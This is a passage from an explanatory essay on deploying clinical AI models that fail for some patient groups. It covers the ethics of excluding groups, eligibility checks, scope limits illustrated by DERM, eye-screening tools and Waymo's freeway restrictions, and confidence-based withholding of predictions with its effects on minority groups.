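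Vandersluis and Savulescu first consider a program from the University of Cambridge that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. Its developers used the records of almost a million women and no men. About one man develops breast cancer for every 100 women who do, and hormonal and other differences make it hard to apply women's results to men. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that withholding the program from women until a version for men existed would have denied many women a benefit without helping men.

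The weakest premise in this case is the second, that the program could have harmed men by recommending the wrong treatment. The developers left men out, so this harm is expected rather than measured. On the hospital's list, men would count as "never tested" rather than "shown to fail". A doctor who treats a man without the program also relies on clinical trials that included few men, so care without the program has some of the same weakness. Excluding men is still a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown that it makes them better off.

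The second case is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, which affects about 30 light-skinned Americans for every dark-skinned one. In 2021 Google released DermAssist, a phone app for identifying skin conditions, to people of all skin tones in Europe. The underlying model's training data had 16,530 samples, 46 of them from people with the darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. The validation data had one such sample out of 4,146, although the model had to distinguish 26 conditions. Google said it had gathered more data before the launch, but it has published no results from real use.

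Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that the decision to exclude dark-skinned people from DermAssist should depend on whether the app does them more harm than good overall. The app may produce many false alarms for these users, but it could still benefit them on balance if the alarms lead more people to a specialist and to effective treatment. In that case everyone should have the app, along with accurate figures for its performance in their own group. If it does dark-skinned users net harm, there is a strong case for restricting it to light-skinned users while the developer collects more data.

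This condition is the same comparison as in the example of the 80 patients, but with all harms and benefits included. Excluding a group is therefore justified only if the model leaves its members worse off than the care they would otherwise receive, not merely because the model performs worse for them than for other groups.

Gallifant and colleagues question the first premise. Developers usually measure a model's benefits under the most favourable conditions in which it will ever be used, so even the favoured group may gain much less than the early results suggest. If that group gains little, delay does it little harm, and the argument against levelling down is much weaker. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that they assume DermAssist benefits light-skinned people.

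### Historic injustice

One objection to giving a new tool to light-skinned patients first is that dark-skinned patients already receive worse care, and this would widen the difference. The shortage of data may result from past mistreatment, including abusive research that led many people to distrust medicine.

Vandersluis and Savulescu first compare exclusion from the app with exclusion from an emergency room. A hospital could admit everyone simply by deciding to, but a developer can't build an accurate melanoma model without the data. They admit that this distinction is imperfect, since the data may be missing only because nobody made the effort to collect them. A university group with a small budget also has a better excuse than Google, which they describe as a $1.5 trillion company.

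The philosopher Derek Parfit held that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but that a large enough benefit to others can still outweigh them. On this view, dark-skinned patients have a claim to priority, which the health service can meet by improving access to dermatologists and collecting data faster. Denying the app to light-skinned patients would not improve anyone's diagnosis.

This reply's argument about harm is convincing. A history of injustice is no reason to give people a tool that will misdiagnose them, and a model can neglect a group while nominally including it. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refined exclusion" for cases where a model looks successful on average, its errors fall mainly on people whom the data describe poorly, and its institution fails to respond.

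The reply is less convincing about delay. Premise 5 is that delay does nothing for the excluded group, but a company that cannot sell its product until it works for everyone has a strong reason to collect the missing data. Vandersluis and Savulescu recognise this problem and want regulators to confirm that there is a good scientific reason for releasing the model in stages and that the developer carries out its plan for the remaining groups on time. Their case for selective deployment therefore depends partly on enforcement that an individual hospital cannot provide.

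### Lost benefits and permanent exclusion

Excluding patients from a model can also harm them if care without it is poor. Dermatology services in Britain receive 1.2 million referrals a year, according to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, of which only 6% turn out to be cancer. One respondent to NICE's consultation on skin-cancer AI argued that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas (another skin cancer) are in non-urgent queues, and that the delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. A hospital that excludes these patients from a model to protect them may return them to a long wait.

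Temporary exclusions may also become permanent. Roughly 3,000 of the about 300,000 new breast cancer cases in the United States each year are in men. Even if researchers obtained every one of these men's records, they would need more than 300 years to match the million records behind the Cambridge program. A useful model for men would need far fewer records, but some groups are so small that no amount of effort will yield enough data.

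Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that such groups may never get a model, and argue that the main duty towards them is to prevent unsafe predictions. For larger groups, they say developers should keep collecting data even when each additional patient costs more to include, and should accept a smaller return the more disadvantaged the group is. A hospital can apply the same reasoning by estimating how long it will take to gather the missing evidence. If it will take nine months, as for the 100 enlarged hearts in the earlier example, the hospital can reasonably call the exclusion temporary. If it will take 50 years, the hospital should tell patients that the exclusion is permanent and plan their care accordingly.

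Excluding one group can also lead to excluding others. Vandersluis and Savulescu note that data on very young women and trans women with breast cancer may be scarce too, and that overlapping exclusions could be hard to manage. In some countries, discrimination law may favour giving everyone the same model even where it harms a group, so a hospital should take legal advice before writing a rule based on sex or race.

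### Mitigated deployment

*Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, BMJ Health & Care Informatics, 2025) proposes an alternative to excluding groups for whom a model is less reliable. Under mitigated deployment, every group gets the model, and the health service builds safety nets into the clinical work to protect those groups. People work alongside the model, and the service continues to evaluate it after release so that data from real use can improve it for all groups. This avoids the main drawbacks of exclusion, which denies patients any benefit from the model and can prevent the service from gathering the evidence needed to include them later.

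The health service in England has adopted something close to this for DERM, a program from Skin Analytics that examines magnified photographs of skin lesions. NICE explains that DERM can discharge a patient from the urgent cancer pathway if it labels the lesion benign. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows hospitals to use DERM while researchers gather more evidence over three years. Daly, Skin Analytics' chief executive, writes in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that a dermatologist should review patients with the two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types after DERM's assessment, so a benign label alone would not end their urgent investigation.

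For patients with black or brown skin, a human decision is required because there is too little evidence, not because DERM has failed. An earlier draft, NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), judged that DERM was probably accurate for these patients, but they made up only about 3% of the data. That is a good reason to choose a milder restriction than exclusion, though these patients still need a dermatologist's time, which DERM is meant to save.

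Whether a safety net is good enough depends on how well clinicians do without the model. In the first region of the earlier example, clinicians miss 28 of the 80 patients with the model and would miss only 20 without it, so a safety net must catch at least 8 of the 28 to match exclusion. In the second region, patients already do better with the model, so mitigated deployment beats exclusion even if the safety net catches nobody.

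Mitigated deployment usually relies on a person to catch the model's errors, but a person who has seen a wrong answer may repeat it. It is therefore most attractive where reviewers have the time and ability to judge cases independently. Without such reviewers, it may amount to expedited deployment with a warning.

### Biological and social reasons for exclusion

In *Generalization*, Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) consider why a model fails for a group. They see biological differences, which partly explain how male and female breast cancer differ, as a more straightforward ground for selective deployment. Excluding people on social or cultural grounds is more troubling, because marginalized people are often missing from medical data for the same reasons that they receive worse care. Restricting a model for the groups missing from its data could then perpetuate the original injustice.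 Vandersluis is also an author of this paper, but it calls for debate on selective deployment without endorsing it.

Biological and social reasons often occur together. Dark skin changes how a lesion looks, but the shortage of photographs of dark skin also has social causes. A wrong diagnosis can harm the patient whatever the reason for it. The reason does affect what the hospital and the developer owe the group afterwards, because money and effort can often correct a shortage with social causes.

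Lee and colleagues warn against using demographic categories as crude stand-ins for biology, and the hospital should consider this when writing the rule that decides which patients the restriction covers. If a skin model fails on dark skin, a rule based on recorded race would withhold the model from some light-skinned Black patients and allow its use on some dark-skinned patients of South Asian descent. A rule based on skin tone would be more accurate and easier to defend.

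Goetz and colleagues say that excluded patients should see an expert clinician, so that their care is equivalent to everyone else's. But a hospital that bought the model because it had too few radiologists may have no expert to send these patients to.

### A decision procedure

Lee and colleagues recommend that a health system choose among four actions at each stage of a model's life: proceed, gather more evidence, restrict the use or add safeguards, and pause or retire the model. They also want each deployment to name the person or body with the authority to restrict or stop it. For an individual failure region, that person could work through these steps:

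1. Check that software or staff can recognise the cases when they arrive. If they can't, and the model's errors there do serious net harm, delay the release or suspend the model. Vandersluis and Savulescu also favour delay where exclusion is unworkable.
2. Compare clinicians' results in the region with and without the model, counting both misses and false alarms.
3. If clinicians do worse with the model, test whether a different threshold reverses the result. If it does not, withhold the predictions, or exclude the cases if the model cannot sensibly process them at all.
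4. If clinicians do better with the model, leave the output available. Where the remaining errors are serious, add a required human decision, and warn users in any case.
5. If nobody has made the comparison or the result is too uncertain, withhold the predictions provisionally where clinicians do well alone. Where they do badly alone, keep the output and require a human decision until better evidence arrives.
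6. Before excluding a group, confirm that qualified staff have time for its members, explain the exclusion to them and set a date for reviewing it.

For step 5, *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) suggests accounting for weak evidence by multiplying a harm's probability by its severity and by the uncertainty of the estimate. Uncertainty is defined as one divided by the confidence in the estimate, so a harm estimated with 50% confidence counts for twice as much as the same harm estimated with certainty. Because the confidence figure is a matter of judgement, the result is better for ranking risks than for measuring them.

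The entry "Male, BMI above 40" on the hospital's list has the status "never tested", so it reaches step 5. Radiologists probably do fairly well without the model, if the breast-screening figures apply here, so the hospital would withhold the predictions while it tests the model on archived films. If the model then found 47% of these men's enlarged hearts, as it does overall, the hospital would return to step 2 and find out whether radiologists do better with or without its predictions.

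## Stopping the model from running outside its scope

A hospital that excludes a group of patients from a model's use must identify them before the model processes their films. It uses an eligibility check, a series of tests that software runs on every case as it arrives. A hospital that withholds predictions needs the same check to decide which to hide, unless its rule depends on the model's own score.

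### The order of the checks

For a chest film, the check could run like this:

1. Identify the patient and the film. The software matches the film to a patient's record and confirms that it is a chest film taken from the right angle.
2. Read the fields that the rule needs, here sex and BMI. The software also rejects impossible values, such as a BMI of 410, and values too old to trust.
3. Test the quality of the image, including its exposure, its sharpness and whether the whole chest is in the frame.
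4. Test whether the film looks unlike those the developer used to train the model.
5. Run the model, refuse the film or route it to a person.

Patient identification comes first because a BMI from the wrong patient's record is worse than no BMI. The quality test comes before the test for unfamiliar films because a badly exposed film also looks unfamiliar, and a radiographer can correct the problem more easily after seeing the message "too dark" than "unfamiliar image".

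Refusing a film returns it to the sender, which makes sense if taking a new film or supplying a missing measurement would solve the problem. A film from a man with a BMI of 43 should go straight to a radiologist, because no retake will make him eligible. Refused films also need a route to a radiologist in case the retake fails. Otherwise, a patient may wait while nobody reads the film. The hospital should use the same route when the check breaks down, for example because the records system is offline.

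Sebin and Karaman Sebin want each system to have a rule, such as giving no output or escalating the case, for inputs outside the conditions in which it was validated. They also suggest tracking how often data are missing and how often inputs look unfamiliar. A sudden rise in either may mean the patients or the equipment have changed.

### Missing fields

Suppose the hospital has no BMI on file for 250 of its 1,000 weekly films. If BMI is missing equally often for all patients, it is missing for about 8 of the 32 men in the failure region. Software that treats "missing" as eligible sends those 8 films to the model. Keeping all 250 from the model excludes those 8, but radiologists must then read the other 242 without a score they could have used.

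The hospital can reduce this cost by reading the sex field first, because a woman's film is eligible whatever her BMI. If half of the 250 films come from men, the software needs to hold only 125:

| Rule for a missing BMI | Leaks a week | Films held needlessly | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the film as eligible | 8 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Hold every film | 0 | 242 | 72.6% |
| Hold men's films only | 0 | 117 | 85.1% |

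Eight leaks a week would include about 33 enlarged hearts a year, of which the model would miss 30. By the earlier estimate, showing the model's output for all 32 men each week would cause 38 additional missed diagnoses a year, so showing it for eight of them would cause nine or ten. If a radiologist needs one more minute to read a film without a score, holding only the men's films takes about 100 hours a year, or 11 hours for each missed diagnosis prevented, compared with about 22 hours if every film is held. These figures are rough, but a hospital can make the same calculation with its own.

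It is often better to collect the missing data, since a radiographer can ask the patient for his height and weight at the X-ray machine. If 100 of the 125 men provide them, the software has to withhold predictions for only the other 25, plus any of the 100 whose BMI puts them in the failure region.

BMI may be missing more often for some patients than for others. Staff may be less likely to weigh patients who arrive as emergencies or cannot stand on the scales. If BMI is missing for half of the men in the failure region, there are 16 leaks a week instead of 8, even if the overall total stays at 250. The hospital can check this by measuring a sample of patients with no BMI on file.

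Some software automatically replaces missing values with the average. Under this rule, every missing BMI would then count as eligible, and out-of-scope cases that got through would be hidden because their records would contain an ordinary-looking number. The eligibility check should therefore read the original field.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. The software converts every film into a list of numbers, as in subgroup discovery, and measures the new film's distance from, say, the tenth-nearest training film. If the distance exceeds a limit, the software treats the film as unfamiliar.

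The hospital or the supplier sets the limit using ordinary films that the developer did not use for training. If 99% of these films pass the limit, it would hold about 10 of every 1,000 ordinary films, or about 10 a week at a hospital that takes 1,000 a week. The test should catch a knee X-ray filed as a chest X-ray, and it may catch films from a new machine that processes images differently. If the supplier will not share the training films or their numbers, the hospital can compare new films with the ones it used in its own test of the model.

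This method detects inputs that look unusual, so it can miss errors on inputs that look familiar. In the chest X-ray test, Bissoto and colleagues took their training and test films from the same collection, so the training data probably included films like those in group A0. The model still missed nine out of ten enlarged hearts in that group. In some patients, an enlarged heart may look like a normal one. If so, the model can misread a new film even when it has many close neighbours.

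If the 32 men's films look no more unusual than anyone else's, a limit that holds 1% of ordinary films will hold one of theirs about every three weeks. Tightening the limit would not help much, because the hospital would have to hold about half of all films to hold half of the men's. The hospital therefore needs the rule based on sex and BMI as well as the distance test. A test based on the model's own confidence has different weaknesses, which matter more for withholding predictions than for scope limits.

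### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Several products detect it from photographs without a specialist reading them, so their scope limits also have to work without a specialist. According to the FDA (2024), the American regulator of medical devices, one of these products, AEYE-DS, is for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Health-care providers may use it with either of two cameras, the Topcon NW400 and the Optomed Aurora.

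AEYE-DS can report that it detected more than mild retinopathy, that it did not, or that the image quality was insufficient. In two American studies with 679 participants in total, people who had never photographed an eye before took the pictures with the Aurora camera. They could submit images up to six times, and the software reported insufficient quality if at least one image was still too poor after that. About 99% of participants eventually had usable images. In the second study, only 75% received a result on the first attempt, so without retakes a quarter would have had no result.

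Other clinics may have more trouble with image quality. Zhu and colleagues write that Google's eye-screening programme in Thailand failed partly because the software could not handle poor images and fragile local infrastructure. A clinic should not treat "insufficient quality" as a harmless result. The cause may be a cataract, for example, which can blur a photograph of the retina, so a patient whose images keep failing may need an eye specialist more than most patients do.

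LumineticsCore, a competing product formerly called IDx-DR, has more explicit exclusions. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* currently limits the product in the US to people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to the Topcon NW400 camera. It excludes pregnant patients, people with certain eye diseases, including macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), and anyone who reports blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct.

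Software can read a patient's age from the record and the camera's model from the image file, but a member of staff has to ask whether the patient sees floaters, because a photograph doesn't show this. The clinic's software can require an answer before it sends the images for analysis. If staff can leave the answer blank, the clinic has the same problem as the hospital with its missing BMIs.

### Skin lesions

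The exclusions for DERM, the skin-lesion program that the health service in England uses, depend even more on staff. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) for version 5.0 restricts it to patients aged 18 or over with a suspicion of skin cancer. It excludes lesions that:

- are open or ulcerated, or that someone has already biopsied
- lie under nails, in the eyes, on mucous membranes, on palms or on soles
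- have hair, tattoos or scars obscuring them
- do not fit completely within the image.

DERM first checks that each image shows skin and is of the expected type, either an ordinary close-up or a dermoscopic image, which staff take through a magnifying lens. It then rejects images that are too dark or blurred. If too few usable images remain, it returns the message "Case suitability checks failed" with a reason for each image. When a dermoscopic image fails, DERM stops even if the ordinary close-ups are good, so it does not base a result on this weaker evidence alone. Lesions on ears and bony places can be hard to photograph sharply enough, so some patients with lesions there may never get a result.

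These checks do not enforce most of the exclusions. DERM analyses only the images and does not use the patient's age or the lesion's location, which other software may record. A sharp photograph of a lesion on the sole of a foot could therefore pass both checks and get a suspected diagnosis. The hospital has to block such cases in the software that submits the images, or rely on the person taking the photograph to know the exclusions.

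NICE's *Committee discussion* explains that patients with lesions on palms or soles, which DERM excludes, typically go straight to a dermatologist. About 25% of lesions on the urgent cancer pathway were ineligible for DERM in the company's NHS data, compared with 16% to 27% in published studies. Dermatologists can assess many of these lesions from photographs, but DERM saves them no time on them. Excluding palms and soles also affects people from Black and Asian ethnic groups more than others, because lesions there are more common in these groups.

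The hospital may also have to follow rules that are stricter than the manufacturer's. In the NHS in England, NICE currently allows DERM only for adults on the urgent pathway, within services that assess skin from photographs, and only while the evidence programme continues. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends getting the patient's informed consent before DERM analyses any images. An eligibility check should therefore include a field for consent and treat a blank one as a refusal.

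A product's scope can change with a new version. Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (2025) excluded all non-dermoscopic images, whereas version 5.0 accepts ordinary photographs in some circumstances. The company expects more false alarms when DERM has only ordinary photographs, and wants hospitals to use them alone only if the patient has no access to dermoscopy or the lesion is too large for the lens. A hospital should link its eligibility rules to the version it runs and review them with every update.

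### Operational design domains

Developers of automated vehicles define the operating scope more formally and call it the operational design domain. It is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself, such as places, types of road, speeds, times of day and weather. Each condition needs a boundary that the vehicle can check. "Good weather" is too vague, but "visibility of at least 150 metres" can work if the sensors can measure it.

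Regulators can write some of these boundaries into their rules or approvals. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for the robotaxi company Waymo in November 2025, adding areas such as San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a rule that bars self-driving heavy trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except to reach their design domain. Sierra Daily News reports that, under rules from April 2026, the DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it.

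A vehicle can detect that it is about to leave its domain by comparing its position with a map, using its sensors to detect rain or traffic cones, or checking forecasts and lists of planned road closures. If it detects a problem before the trip, it can choose another route or decline the trip. If conditions change on the way, a car with a driver can prompt the driver to take over. A robotaxi without a driver has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and stopping somewhere safe.

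Some medical models need a similar rule for when a patient leaves the model's scope. For example, a model might score a patient's risk of deterioration every hour on an ordinary ward but never have been tested in intensive care. When the patient moves there, the software has to stop scoring and remove the last score from the screen, or staff may continue to rely on it.

### Waymo's freeway limits

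Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving repeatedly in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator in July, lists six events in Phoenix in April when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

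Waymo then recalled the driving software on 3,871 vehicles. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one, and freeway trips began to resume on 25 June. But three more cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame in November, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, noting that an earlier restriction and corrective measures had not prevented the new incidents.

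Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide and filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on the remedy the next day and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles.

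A limit on construction zones depends on the car recognising them, which the software did badly. A ban on freeways needs only a map, but it is much broader, so passengers lose many trips that would have been safe. The hospital similarly loses useful scores when it holds every film with a missing BMI. But when software can't reliably recognise the failure region, the organisation may be able to enforce a limit only on a larger region with a clear boundary.

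Software can also recognise a problem and then respond wrongly. Waymo's July filing attributes the May construction-zone events partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that detected flood water it might be unable to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and slowed but kept going. Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day for times and places with a higher risk of flooding. A hospital should therefore test the whole sequence by sending excluded films through the system and confirming that no score appears.

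### Workarounds and use outside the label

People sometimes work around a scope limit because it slows them down. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite field evaluations that found workarounds when clinics introduced AI. In the invented hospital, if the software is holding a film because the patient's BMI is missing, a radiographer might type in 25 to release it. If scored films get a report in two hours and unscored films wait two days, staff may do this to help the patient.

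The hospital can make workarounds harder by recording who changes a field, comparing new values with earlier ones, and looking for an unusual number of BMIs just below the limit. But it will probably achieve more by removing the reason for workarounds. An "unable to measure" button that sends the film promptly to a radiologist gives staff an honest option that is as quick as inventing a number.

A change of equipment can also take a model outside its scope unintentionally, as when a clinic's approved phone breaks and a nurse photographs a lesion with another one. Skin Analytics' *What do we mean by hardware?* warns that DERM may not perform as expected with cameras the company has not reviewed. The company reports somewhat different results even among the phones in its own research, with an AUROC for squamous cell carcinoma among biopsied lesions of 0.89 for two iPhone models and 0.85 for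 a Samsung phone. Image files often record the camera's model, so the submitting software can automatically reject images from unapproved cameras.

Clinicians may also deliberately use a product outside its label. American law generally lets doctors use an authorised device for purposes that the label does not list, and this can be reasonable when the alternatives are worse, but the published accuracy may no longer apply. The AEYE-DS studies enrolled only people without visual symptoms, so they provide no figures for a patient who reports floaters. Such a patient might have a detached retina, and FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* for IDx-DR warns that the software detects only diabetic retinopathy. A negative result could delay urgent treatment.

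A hospital that wants to use the model on patients outside its scope should treat the new group as "never tested" and have the person responsible for the restriction approve the change in advance. If individual clinicians can switch off the eligibility check whenever they disagree with it, the scope limit works only as a warning.

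## Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong

A scope limit works only if software can recognise the failure region before the model runs. Such a limit can't catch scattered errors that no rule describes, or a region such as group A6, which depends on the model's own output. In these cases the hospital can let the model run and withhold the predictions that are most likely to be wrong. The simplest way to choose them is by the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top answer. Software withholds any prediction whose confidence is below a set threshold.

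### Coverage and selective risk

Two figures describe how well such a threshold works. If *s* is the confidence of a prediction and *t* is the threshold, then:

- Coverage: C(t) = P(s ≥ t), or predictions kept ÷ all cases
- Selective risk: R(t) = P(prediction is wrong | s ≥ t), or wrong predictions kept ÷ predictions kept

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a model by its risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. The hospital sets a maximum selective risk and looks for the threshold that gives the highest coverage without exceeding it.

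A low selective risk can hide a high rate of missed cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract. Accuracy was 68% on all images and 85% on the quarter with the highest confidence. Most of this gain came from normal images. Specificity on the kept images was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61%, so the model missed about four in ten of their abnormalities. An expert still had to review the withheld 75%, which held most of the remaining work of finding abnormalities. Reports of selective risk should therefore always include coverage and count misses and false alarms separately.

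### Chow's rule

To choose a threshold, the hospital can compare the loss from a wrong prediction with the loss from having a person review the case. Suppose these losses are 1 and 0.1, in any unit. If the model's top answer has probability *p* of being right, using it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The hospital should withhold the prediction when this is greater than 0.1, which happens when *p* is below 0.9.

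This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in the recognition of printed characters. For a review cost of *c*, the threshold is 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require an exact probability. If a review costs 0.2, it does not matter whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the review cost differ between cases. A hospital with one radiologist on duty at night might set the cost at 0.2 for night cases and 0.1 for day cases.

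The cost of a review should include the reviewer's mistakes. If the radiologist's time costs 0.1 and the radiologist is wrong in 5% of these cases, the total cost is 0.15 and the threshold falls to 0.85.

Misses and false alarms also rarely have the same cost. In the invented hospital, the model leaves 1,574 films from men with a high BMI unflagged each year, and 92.4% of these negative results are right because most of the men have normal hearts. With the costs above, the rule would show all of these results, including the 120 misses. If a miss costs 10 instead of 1, each negative result has an expected cost of 0.76 and the rule withholds it. A negative result is worth using only if the probability of disease is below the review cost divided by the cost of a miss, which is 1% here. At that threshold, the rule would probably withhold many negative results for other patients too, since about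 9% of unflagged films in the full chest X-ray test showed an enlarged heart.

Chow's rule also assumes that the model alone decides the cases where it gives a prediction. That is true of a program that discharges patients without a doctor. In the hypothetical hospital, a radiologist reads every film, so the hospital should rely on the earlier comparison of radiologists' results with and without the model.

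### Recalibration within a failure region

The rule gives the right answer only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the model gives a set of predictions a confidence of 0.95, and about 95% of them are right across all patients but only 70% are right in one failure region. The software should then treat a confidence of 0.95 in that region as 0.70. This raises the expected loss from using such a prediction from 0.05 to 0.30, so the rule withholds it.

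To recalibrate the region, the hospital collects cases from it with known diagnoses, sorts them by the model's stated confidence, and replaces each stated figure with the share of those predictions that were right. This may take fewer cases than expected, because the hospital only needs to know whether the true figure is above or below the threshold. If 28 of 40 predictions with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right, the 95% interval runs from 55% to 82%, which is entirely below the 0.9 threshold, so the decision to withhold is clear. If 35 of the 40 are right, the interval runs from 74% to 95%, which includes the threshold, so the hospital needs more cases.

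Recalibrating all patients together would not solve the problem, because it usually changes the confidence scores without changing their order. If a prediction in the failure region has the same score as one elsewhere, the two scores remain equal after recalibration, and both predictions are withheld or neither is, whatever the threshold. Only a separate correction for the region can move its predictions down the ranking.

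Models that write their answers as text produce probabilities for the next piece of text, and turning these into the probability of a diagnosis requires further calculation. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical model to assign probabilities directly to a list of possible answers. In three of four types of task, one measure of the mismatch between confidence and correctness was 9 to 126 times smaller than for a text-writing version of the same model, with similar accuracy. The two versions were also trained differently, which may explain part of the improvement.

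### How one threshold can fail a minority

A threshold can improve the overall results while making them worse for the patients it was meant to protect. Imagine a model that makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them for a minority group in which it often fails. The hospital withholds the 200 predictions with the lowest confidence:

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
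| Errors | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| Withheld | 190, including 30 errors | 10, including 1 error | 200, including 31 errors |
| Kept | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Errors among those kept | 15 (2.1%) | 19 (21.1%) | 34 (4.25%) |
| Coverage | 78.9% | 90% | 80% |

The overall error rate falls by about a third, from 6.5% to 4.25%. But the minority's error rate rises from 20% to 21.1%, because only one in ten of the minority predictions the hospital withheld was wrong, compared with one in five of all minority predictions. Withholding predictions raises a group's error rate whenever the withheld ones are more accurate than the group's average.

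*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that withholding predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups in real models. The paper tested models on five collections of images and text. As the confidence threshold for answering rose, average accuracy improved on all five, but accuracy for the group that started lowest fell steadily on one collection, of celebrity photographs, and rose and fell on three others. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group improved from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of the cases. The next-worst group improved from 77% to 95%, so the gap widened.

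One of the collections with mixed results contained 156,848 chest X-rays, on which the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube. Some of these patients have not yet been diagnosed or treated, and they would benefit most from a correct prediction. If the absence of a tube makes the model confident that there is no fluid, a confidence threshold will not withhold the wrong prediction.

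Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical reference that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions as the model but chooses which ones to keep at random, regardless of group. In the example above, the reference would reduce the minority's error rate to about 14%. The real models did substantially worse than the reference on the worst-performing group.

They explain this by plotting a model's confidence as a positive number when it is right and a negative number when it is wrong. A confidence threshold withholds the predictions near zero. If a group's results form a symmetrical hump centred above zero, the threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and accuracy rises. If the hump is centred below zero, meaning the model is wrong more often than right, accuracy falls. This holds for a broad family of symmetrical humps, including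 the bell curve. A group with more than 50% accuracy can also lose accuracy if it has a long tail of confident errors, as the worst groups in the X-rays and in a collection of bird photographs did.

Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise error in the worst-performing group instead of average error, raising the threshold helped all groups at similar rates, although small gaps remained on the X-ray and bird datasets. This method requires group labels in the training data, and a hospital that has bought a finished model usually can't retrain it.

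### Rare conditions

Confidence can be equally misleading for rare diagnoses. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that use records and chest X-rays to identify 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. For their main model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points over all patients, but 49 points among patients who had the condition and 9 among those who did not.

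Part of this difference comes from how the measure works. If a condition affects 7% of patients and a model gives everyone a probability of 7%, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but for the patients who have the condition it is wrong with 93% confidence. The large figure therefore does not prove that the model's probabilities are false. It does show why a confidence threshold is a poor safeguard against missing rare conditions, since many of the misses are confident negatives.

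The main model's AUROC was 0.739 on all predictions, but averaged 0.705 when low-confidence predictions were withheld at a range of thresholds. Rescaling all its probabilities with a single correction left that average unchanged. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, but few of the gains for individual conditions were statistically significant. For a rare condition, the hospital would do better to penalize misses more heavily, as in the extended version of Chow's rule, than to use one confidence threshold for both positive and negative predictions.

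### Groups that lose too many predictions

In the example of 1,000 predictions, the system withheld too few of the bad predictions about the minority. A system can also withhold far more predictions for one group than for others. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), models tend to be most uncertain about groups that are scarce in their data, so withholding uncertain predictions can widen existing disparities. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for not serving certain people.

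To detect either problem, the hospital can calculate coverage and selective risk for each group *g* separately:

- Group coverage: C_g(t) = P(s ≥ t | group g)
- Group risk: R_g(t) = P(prediction is wrong | s ≥ t, group g)

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, used these measures to examine models that match photographs with written descriptions. They reported group risks only if the model answered at least 25 cases in each group. On photographs of birds, they set a threshold meant to keep 80% of predictions. When they measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores, the least-served group's coverage was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using the highest score alone reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate among kept predictions by about 2 points.

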